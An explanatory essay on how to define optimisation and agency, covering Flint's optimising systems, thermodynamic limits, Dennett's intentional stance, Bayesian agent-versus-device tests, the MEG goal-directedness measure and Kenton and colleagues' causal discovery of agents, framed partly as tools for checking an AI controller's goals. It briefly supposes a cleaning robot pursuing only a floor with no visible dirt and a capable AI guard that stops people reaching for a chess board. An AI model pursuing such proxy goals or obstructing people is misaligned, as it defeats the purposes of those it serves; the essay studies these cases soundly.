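Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Suppose a robot is added to the valley to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone will leave the ball stuck behind it, but a capable robot will lift the ball over. Flint uses "robustness" to mean how many kinds of disturbance a system can take and how large they can be. The robot makes the system more robust in most ways but introduces new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in the wrong part of its memory could disable it, whereas tiny changes to a ball and a valley rarely matter.

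Duality is the extent to which one can divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase is highly dual. The robot can easily adjust if someone moves the vase, but small changes to the robot may stop the whole process. A reader suggested identifying the optimiser by this fragility, but also gave a counterexample, an AI system built to keep working when one of its servers fails.

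The last property, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Editing a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, and reversing a sign could make the other robot push the ball to the top of the hill. No such change would make a ball without a robot roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in all its cells. Flint thought that retargetability might be close to what people mean by an agent. One commenter added that retargeting works better upstream of a system's decisions than downstream. Turning up a thermostat's dial or making its sensor read too low can make it heat a room to a higher temperature, but tampering with the boiler is less likely to work.

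### Why Flint would not say which part is the optimiser

The tree is Flint's main example of a system that does not divide into an optimiser and a thing being optimised. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it is not present in the patch of ground where a tree grows and does not drive that tree's growth. DNA is a better candidate for the optimiser, since small changes to it can disable a tree. But nearly every cell has a copy, damaging a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint concluded that no part of the tree is the optimiser, even though the tree and its surroundings together are an optimising system.

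Flint gave the same kind of answer to Filan's liver example. He regarded the liver as a necessary part of the system formed by the earner and the economy, and compared asking whether it is the part doing the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He proposed dropping the idea of an optimiser in such cases and asking only about whole systems.

This avoids the absurd conclusion about the liver, but a developer deciding whether to deploy Filan's controller needs an answer about the controller itself, not about the controller and the world together. Flint's examples suggest a partial answer, since he allowed that some systems, such as a robot and its vase, can be approximately divided into parts. He also classed a network that identifies faces, passing each image through its layers once, as an AI system but not an optimising system. However, the same kind of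 network could steer a car, and the car, network and road together might well be an optimising system, so examining the network alone would not settle whether it is part of one.

The disturbance test has one advantage over ordinary testing, because dropping a dust sheet into a simulated room would give evidence about whether the cleaning robot is heading for a clean floor or only for one with no visible dirt. But the developer has to think of the dust sheet first, and has to run the controller, which Filan had hoped to avoid.

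### How large is the basin?

The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, but Flint did not specify how much smaller or how to measure the size of either. One reader showed that this can be exploited by adding any number of dummy variables to the description of a system and stipulating that they all go to zero after each step. The target set stays the same size, while the basin doubles with every two-valued variable. With 100 such variables, the target's share of the basin is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than before, so a dull system looks like a very powerful optimiser. The same problem arises with a program that repeatedly sets one variable to zero, because using a larger variable makes the program look more powerful.

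As a remedy, the reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the system. Observers might still disagree about which description is simplest, and the reader hoped, without much confidence, for a theorem limiting how far they could differ. Flint already had a partial defence, because he insisted on using a system's physical states instead of variables in a model. This excludes dummy variables that exist only in the model, but not a real memory bank that clears itself every second.

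Infinite spaces cause a different problem, because a target can contain as many points as its basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of an algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends up in a small interval around a square root. The interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line, although the algorithm has clearly narrowed the range of possible values. Measuring sets by length would help, but the choice of length would need to be justified, just as outcome measures need a justified baseline.

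### The metal bar and the second law

A metal bar reaches a uniform temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, and does so again if someone warms one end with a match. One reader therefore asked whether the bar is an optimiser. If it is, then so is every closed system that becomes more disordered, as closed systems do under the second law of thermodynamics.

Flint's reason for excluding the universe may also exclude the bar, since disordered states make up almost all the possible ones, but this depends on how one counts states. Suppose the bar holds 100 packets of heat, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, and call the temperature even if the left half has between 40 and 60 of them. If a state is the number of packets on the left, 21 of the 101 states are even, so the bar moves into a fairly small target. If a state is an exact arrangement of the packets, about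 96% of the states are even, so the target is hardly smaller than the full set of states.

Exact counting may also exclude systems that Flint wanted to include. Another reader pointed out that a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box must increase the disorder of the box as a whole, however orderly the mushroom is. This means there are more exact arrangements of the mushroom and its waste heat than of the spores and soil. The same is true of the sealed patch of ground with its tree. Flint knew that any sealed system eventually decays, and he suggested assuming an outside source of power or considering only a limited period, but neither change solves the counting problem.

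*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, December 2025) stated the difficulty more exactly. The laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different exact states of a closed system never turn into the same state. A closed system as a whole therefore can't funnel many exact states into a few. Part of it can, but the uncertainty that part loses has to move to the rest of the system, unless it was already shared with another part. Daniel C distinguished three ways for an agent to reduce the uncertainty in a part.

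The first is to release waste heat into the surroundings, as a refrigerator does. The second is to store the uncertainty in memory. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be heads or tails and the agent's memory is blank. The agent looks at the coin, records what it sees, and turns it over if it is tails. The coin is now certainly heads, but the memory could contain either record, so one bit of uncertainty has moved from the coin to the memory.

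The third way uses information that the agent already has. If *H* stands for uncertainty in bits and *I* for the information that two things share, then:

*H*(memory and coin) = *H*(memory) + *H*(coin) − *I*(memory; coin)

If an agent starts with a correct record of the coin, the total uncertainty of the agent and coin together is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. After the agent turns the coin to heads if necessary, the total is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 bit. The coin has become certain, and uncertainty has not increased elsewhere.

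This rescues the version of Flint's definition in which "some part of the universe" moves to a small target set. It also bears on a trick bottle cap, proposed by one of his readers, that would let water molecules in but never out. Given time, all the water in a sealed room would end up in the bottle, so the bottle and room would be an optimising system. But a cap that did this without using power or keeping some kind of record would break the second law.

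Clearing real dummy variables also has a physical consequence, since clearing 100 random bits of memory moves 100 bits of uncertainty elsewhere. That is some reason to count it as a physical achievement, even if an uninteresting one. Daniel C also proposed measuring the disorder of a state by the length of the shortest program that could print a description of it. This length depends on the programming language, but he argued that the effect is small for realistic choices. If so, an agent's capacity for optimisation would be an objective fact about its physical state.

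### Optimising in one step

A symbolic solver can also minimise the function (*x*² − 2)² without successive estimates. It sets the gradient 4*x*(*x*² − 2) to zero, finds the solutions 0, √2 and −√2, and compares the function's values there, which are 4, 0 and 0. Most people would call this optimisation. But if someone changes the 2 to a 3 halfway through, the solver will return √3, and the later steps won't correct the mistake.

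One of Flint's critics thought this a serious objection, because the usual mathematical statement of an optimisation problem doesn't involve time. Flint replied that one-step methods are rarer than they look, since many contain a repeated procedure, for example to compute a square root. But he accepted that his definition departs from ordinary usage. He was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite interference, which he thought were central to AI and agency. Another reader proposed calling timeless optimisers "maximisers" and keeping "optimiser" for anything that improves step by step.

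The repeated procedure inside a solver works on a smaller problem than the solver does, with a different objective. The critic also argued that if an AI system reasons this way, finding out what its inner procedures optimise may not reveal what the whole system optimises.

### Goals without a target set

Some goals do not correspond to any set of target states. A traveller who wants to go as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed she has reached. Flint had noticed the same problem with the bank balance, which has no upper limit.

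A guard raises the opposite problem. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once anyone moves a piece. It never puts the pieces back, so the basin is the same as the target set, and under Flint's definition the guard is no different from the bottle cap. One possible answer is to choose a narrower target, in which the pieces are in place and nobody is about to touch them. The guard does restore that state, by stopping people who reach for the board. But this works only because someone who already knew about the guard chose the target to fit it.

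Several readers preferred to replace the target set with a utility function, so that a system optimises if it keeps moving to better states. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* uses less structure, requiring only that states be ordered from worse to better and times from earlier to later. A system optimises while it moves to higher-ranked states as time passes. The traveller qualifies whenever she speeds up, and so does a ball rolling downhill, if lower positions rank higher. Comparing how strongly two paths optimise takes more than an ordering, and Dovetail would add probabilities or utilities for this. The definition also needs some restriction on which orderings count, because any path that never repeats a state moves up some ordering.

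### Attractors as weak optimisers

Mathematicians call a target set with a basin around it an attractor. A later review of *The ground of optimization* argued that Flint's definition adds nothing to this concept. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will still head for the target, so the clause about disturbances is redundant.

The reviewer is right about disturbances that only move the system to another state. A barrier across the valley is different, because it changes how the ball moves from a given position, unless the configuration space already includes barriers. Recent mathematics separates the two cases. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) calls an attractor and its basin robust if they remain an attractor and its basin, with probability one, across a family of systems with different parameters. It uses "resilience"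 only for a system's ability to reject noise. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) compares ways of measuring how well each attractor of a system withstands disturbance. Such measures could make Flint's talk of degrees more precise, but someone with physical knowledge of the system must first choose sensible attractors.

Dovetail accepts that attractors, even very simple ones, are optimisers. *Defining optimization* calls them "boring" and treats agents as the more interesting class. It also allows optimisation to be temporary, since many physical systems eventually pass through all their possible states.

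Accepting attractors makes a great many things optimisers. A galaxy with a black hole at its centre would be an optimising system for a larger black hole, because the black hole pulls in matter and grows. The reviewer also cited runaway global warming, and thought that a category containing both this and advanced AI was too broad to help with either risk. To fix this, the reviewer proposed defining agency as optimisation plus learning. An agent, unlike a ball that rolls to the bottom of its own valley, can reach its goal in many different worlds without being told in advance which one it is in.

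Others have added a requirement about energy. In 2023 the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposed that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin, but he limited this to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing flow of energy. He added this limit to exclude a ball in a bowl, which the 1943 account also excludes. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that the limit also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation whose moving patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but which has no obvious energy variable. The paper suggests that properties such as the shape of the basin may be enough to measure goal-directedness, but leaves the question open.

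Information may separate the ball from the agent better than energy does. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much any controller can reduce uncertainty about the state of a system:

reduction in uncertainty ≤ the most that any blind controller could achieve + *I*(action; initial state)

A blind controller acts without any information about the initial state. If it can only turn a coin over or leave it alone, it can't reduce the uncertainty about which side will face up. A controller that always gets heads must therefore have at least one bit of information about which side faced up at the start. The ball needs no such information, because the valley's slopes bring it to the bottom wherever in the valley it starts.

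The theorem is weak when a blind controller can make the outcome predictable in a useless way. If the task is to go out dressed for the weather, someone who always stays at home gets a perfectly predictable result without ever doing the task. A 2026 version avoids this by measuring how close the results come to a chosen goal instead of how predictable they are.

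## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

Under Flint's definition, someone has to choose the target set. Another approach is to look for the goal that best predicts what a system does, and call the system an agent only if that goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanical description would. People do something similar when they play against a chess computer. They can't follow its electronics, so they work out its best move and expect the computer to play it.

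### Dennett's stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used the chess computer to distinguish three "stances", or ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, as when we expect a branch to break under snow. From the design stance, we assume that each part will work as designed, as when we expect a match to light. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as rational. We work out what it ought to want and, from what it can perceive, what it ought to believe, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go to the cheese without having studied mice.

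The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone improving its program takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. In 1971 he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to the computer gives good predictions, not that it really has them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the physical and intentional stances using examples from Dennett. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it takes that path instead of another. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple.

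Orseau and colleagues' example of a game-playing computer was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its policy network plays well even without the full program's search. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. They therefore thought there was a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards the network, even though it only reacts to the current position. On this account, a system can be an agent without searching through possible futures.

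Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, did not count a lectern as a believer, because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and Dennett had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

### Devices against agents

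Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They considered systems that receive an input and return an output at each step. They described a device directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with no goal, and an agent by the function it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so they calculated which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

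1. List the possible devices and give each a starting weight. Each device assigns a probability to the observed outputs, given the inputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is *M*_d.
2. List the possible goals and work out the best actions for each. Assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over all the goals and over different values of ε to get *M*_g.
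3. Start with even odds between device and agent, and apply Bayes' rule:

*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*_g ÷ (*M*_g + *M*_d)

One experiment tested this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device can respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible fixed rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and its best moves are calculated from the full map.

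The device mixture does well when the triangle does the same thing every time it is in the same situation. It gives each move a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation arises. If the triangle keeps turning right in that situation, the probability of a right turn rises to 2/5, then 3/6, 4/7 and so on. The first six right turns together have a probability of 1/84. A tight loop of four moves, repeated six times, therefore has a probability of about one in 50 million. Random guessing would produce those 24 moves about once in 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tries.

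The agent mixture predicts the triangle's moves well when they lead efficiently to a balloon. Suppose the triangle takes 19 steps, each time choosing the only best move. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of 1/20 if the target balloon is specified, and at least 1/80 after allowing for the choice among four balloons. Random guessing would produce the same path about once in 275 billion tries.

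Orseau and colleagues reported each mixture's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture assigns to the path. A lower value means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 99.99% |
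| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the path is *e* to the power 6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. Since the starting odds were even, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or about 99.9%.

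The 66-step path still counts as an agent's, even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule does not explain the path well. Recognising agency in inefficient behaviour is an advantage over any test that requires near-perfect performance.

The 92% probability that the calculation gives to the device for random movement is less informative than it looks, because the calculation assumes that one of the two explanations must be right. Neither is good, since a model that gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

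The verdict also depends on which kinds of agent are considered. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When agents had to keep a single goal, the agent explanation scored 92.14, much worse than the device explanation's 64.49, so the triangle was classed as almost certainly a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation's score for the same path improved to 30.30, and the triangle was classed as almost certainly an agent.

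For systems outside the grid world, Orseau and colleagues suggested listing every device that a computer program can describe, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program. But a program can contain a general-purpose planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by combining the planner with a description of the agent's goal. Because the planner has a fixed length, observations can favour the agent description over the device description only by a limited amount, however long the observer watches. Penalising slow programs makes this rewriting less effective, because planning is slow. But if the penalty for planning applies to devices and not to agents, almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they proposed a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They described the resulting probability as subjective, because it depends on the observer's assumptions.

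### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

The probability that a system is an agent does not indicate how closely it pursues its goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They define a system's decisions as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict them well by assuming they optimise that function.

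To make this precise, they needed to know what a system with a given goal would do if it were not perfect at pursuing it. For each level of expected utility that a system could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume nothing beyond that level of success. Out of all these policies, they choose the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

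MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of the most-random policies. The sum is over the system's decisions, *d* is the option it takes, π′(*d*) is the probability π′ gives that option in the same situation, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. When there is one decision, the most-random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to β times its expected utility. The number β measures rationality: 0 means moving at random, and larger values mean choosing the better option more reliably. The best fit is β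 = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8. Then:

- the average log probability under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50;
- the average log probability under random guessing is ln ½ = −0.69;
- MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

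Multiplying all utilities by a constant, or adding one to them, leaves maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) unchanged. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A bottle cap also scores zero if it has only one option, because the maximum score for a single decision is the logarithm of the number of options, and log 1 is zero. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because a longer series of good decisions is stronger evidence that the success is not an accident.

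If the tester does not know the goal, they can find the highest MEG score across many utility functions that depend on a chosen set of variables. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this version and the known-goal version in a 4-by-10 grid, where a system has to reach a corner while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as the system's moves were made more random. When the goal region was enlarged, the score for the official goal fell, because success had become easier and was weaker evidence of optimisation. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the system headed for the nearest goal squares and its behaviour looked like pursuit of those squares alone.

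They also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. A tester can therefore look for long-term goals without waiting for the long term, because a system aiming at a result next week will already show goal-directedness towards the variables it must affect tomorrow. But the same theorem means that a tester cannot tell from a high score whether a variable is the system's final goal or a step towards another one.

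The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the variables are the system's own actions, any policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, since one can always suppose that it wants to act exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues concluded that we would learn little from scoring a language model against the text it writes. If the tester leaves out the variable the system is aiming at, the score may be far too low.

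Another limit of MEG is that it describes behaviour only in the conditions under which someone measures it. In the bare training room, the cleaning robot from the first section scores the same for the goal of a clean floor as for the goal of a floor with no visible dirt. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a true goal from one that correlates with it.

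### When the observer has the source code

Filan objected that definitions like these fail for an observer who can compute the system's behaviour from its code. The philosopher Robert Nozick put a more extreme version to Dennett, in which Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, as engineers can with a thermostat. If having beliefs means that one's behaviour is best predicted by ascribing beliefs, then humans seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

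Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They might predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. A Martian who did not know this would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it for prediction.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near miss on the way, and has no idea how the human did it. Dennett concluded that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional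 stance, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective".

This reply gives Filan's chess program the same status for everyone, because predicting good moves works as well for the programmer as for the opponent, even if the programmer has no need to do it. But the reply conflicts with Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, which was that we already knew what it would do, since the programmer can also already know what the chess program will do. To count the program as an agent and exclude the lectern, Dennett needs a standard that does not depend on what the observer already knows.

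The length of a description is one such standard. "It stays where it is" is shorter than any account of the lectern's desires, while a list of AlphaGo's parameters is long even for someone who has the file. If the weights Orseau and colleagues give to explanations depend only on length, gaining access to the code does not change whether the system counts as an agent. But they also considered weights that reflect the observer's knowledge and computing power, and Filan's objection still applies to those.

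MEG avoids the objection differently, because it compares the goal's predictions with random guessing rather than with the best mechanical explanation. A programmer who can predict the mouse perfectly from its code will still get 0.69. But MEG doesn't distinguish a system that optimises from one that merely reacts in the right way. A clockwork toy that always rolls towards the smell of cheese scores 0.69, and so does a mouse that compares routes and chooses the best one.

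Neither method provides the check Filan wanted, because both start from behaviour. MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment or a simulation of it, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

### Too many goals to choose from

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests MEG on awkward versions of the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue it. The mouse's MEG score for goal-directedness towards cheese is zero whether it searches every corner or sits still. This seems reasonable, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score possible in this case.

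MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for goals rather than a lack of goals. But anyone watching the mouse search would see plenty of evidence that it has a goal. The formula leaves this evidence out because it uses the actual grid rather than the grid the mouse believes it is in. The outcome criterion failed for the same reason in the case of the woman who pressed a button because she falsely believed it created paintings.

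In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. If both directions have the same utility, the formula gives zero. But if the tester considers goals about the mouse's route, a mouse that always turns left may score highly.

Their broadest objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, cheese now, or simply to stop being hungry, and the same run could fit all of these goals. MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment produced a mild case of this when the goal region was enlarged, since a policy that was optimal for the broad goal also fitted a narrower one.

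Adding a second mouse makes the calculation difficult. If the mice compete and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's good moves now depend on how the other reasons, and the work needed to solve such problems grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. A score measures how well a formal model fits the system, and another model may fit equally well. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, but would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents.

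A research programme on "as-if agency" offers a more mathematical argument. It studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it is one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer then looks for a goal and supposed surroundings that together would make those responses the best possible. The surroundings represent what the system believes and need not be real, which allows for the mouse that is wrong about the cheese.

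The same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once. On its first step, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and moving to room X, and a 10% chance of failing and moving to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. The best policy is always to choose B, since a second success is worth nothing. An observer could explain this choice by saying that the system believes it is in Y, or that it thinks X is more likely but has nothing left to gain there. Both explanations fit all its behaviour.

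McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic (non-random) behaviour is the uniquely best policy for some goal and beliefs. Much as in the lectern example, they suppose the system believes that a single departure from its behaviour would remove any chance of success. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), goes further and questions whether a method that starts with ready-made classes of agents and non-agents can, in principle, tell the two apart.

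The theorem rules out a test that uses behaviour alone, but not one that also prefers some goals over others. The contrived goal has to spell out all of the system's behaviour, so describing it takes about as long as describing the system as a device. A method that prefers short descriptions would give it very little weight, and Orseau and colleagues' grid world excludes it altogether by allowing only four goals. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank readings, and they doubt that the contrived ones would often be useful.

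Abel and colleagues treat such a preference as part of the observer's frame. They argue that the observer also has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins. If a learning system processes images with a neural network, the observer could count the whole network as the agent, or count only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. Whether a system adapts to circumstances also depends on what the observer means by adapting. A fixed policy adapts if that means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing its response to the same input. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power, the basis of the intentional stance, might serve as a principle for choosing among frames, but they leave open which principles are defensible.

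### Agency as a mechanical fact

A reader of Filan's 2018 post claimed that optimisers depend entirely on the observer, existing only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things. Bubbles in boiling water are born, grow, split and die, rather like bacteria, but nobody thinks of them as agents, because we know how they work and can make more at will. The reader thought a worm or a bacterium might lose its apparent agency in the same way once we understood it.

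Filan disagreed. He argued that understanding a mechanism can show that a thing is an agent as well as that it is not, and he gave UCB, the algorithm for choosing among uncertain options, as a counterexample. We can explain the bubbles through physics without referring to any comparison of options, but a full explanation of UCB has to include the step where it compares them.

Realists like Filan can accept that many goals fit the same behaviour and still hold that there is a fact of the matter. Two chess programs could make the same move in every position of a test, even though one looks up its moves in a table and the other searches through possible continuations. Every measure based on those moves gives the two programs the same score, but anyone can confirm the difference from the code. The difference has consequences, since the table is useless in a position it does not contain.

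Rajcic and Søgaard have two replies to the idea that goals are inside the system. One is that a system need not represent its whole goal internally. A mouse may learn to find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow, so the goal depends partly on its surroundings. Filan could use this example to support his own view, because the colour will guide the mouse in a room that also contains a lemon, just as the camera reading would guide the cleaning robot in a room with a dust sheet.

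Rajcic and Søgaard also reply that different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against realism, because sorting data points into two classes hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a different kind of program might have succeeded. The result does suggest that finding a goal in the weights takes more than comparing raw numbers.

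Dennett's position is closer to realism than his emphasis on prediction suggests. An ordinary thermostat would work just as well if someone connected it to a water tank or a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. He imagined giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, the information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition requires more complicated internal machinery and makes the thermostat harder to use for anything except heating a room. Dennett argued that being predictable from beliefs and desires in such varied circumstances severely constrains how a system works internally. This constraint does not apply to the stone and the lectern, because the few things they do require no internal machinery.

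## Agency as adapting when consequences change

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a water pipe completely, so anyone who judges it only by results will find it optimal for stopping the flow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that an observer should also consider what a system would do in other circumstances. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

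Kenton and colleagues used this contrast to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The idea is that an agent acts as it does because it expects a certain result, so it should act differently when it has reason to expect a different one.

They had two complaints about tests based on compression, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of devices with agents. The first concerns very simple systems. If a system only ever chooses between left and right, "it goes left" is already about as short as a description can be, so describing the system by its goal can't make the description shorter. Yet such a system can still change its choice when the consequences change. The second complaint is that these tests use only what the system actually does, so they may mistake a lucky fit for agency. This objection is weak for the rock,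 which a preference for short descriptions rules out just as it rules out Dennett's lectern. It is stronger for a system whose complicated behaviour happens to suit a goal.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

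*P*(cheese, choosing right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

*P*(cheese, choosing left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should therefore go right. Changing either the ice or the usual place of the cheese reverses this, and changing both restores it:

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
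| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that switches sides in this pattern is an agent by the causal definition. A wind-up mouse that always rolls right does just as well in the first row but fails the test because it still rolls right in the second.

The real mouse needs a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice many times and changing where the cheese usually is for the whole series, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has learned its habits, is a different experiment, because the mouse has no way of knowing about the move and will go right as before.

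### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues make the test precise by using two levels of variable. Ordinary variables describe which way the mouse chooses to go in a single round, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the 0.75 probability, the one for getting the cheese is the 0.9 probability, and the one for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

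Scientists often assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. Moving the cheese, for example, should not make the ice more slippery. Agents are an exception, because an agent's decision rule depends on the mechanisms of things that happen after it acts. The algorithm looks for this kind of dependence:

1. Pick two mechanisms and hold all the others fixed. Change the first and see whether the second responds. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to the cheese's usual place.
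2. Check whether the first variable matters for its own sake, by cutting its effects on anything further along. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut and the response remains.
3. Check that the response is for the sake of a consequence, by cutting the effects of the responding variable. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, its decision rule should stop responding to the cheese.
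4. Where a response passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the variable it responds to a goal.

The algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a goal, and gives its position neither label.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the labels are correct under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Agents must make the best choice in every situation the experimenter creates and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to set every mechanism at will. Separate agents must have separate goals. If a robot and the person it is helping share a goal, the algorithm counts them as one agent.

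The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accepted that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice of frame. Abel and colleagues later argued the same about agency in general.

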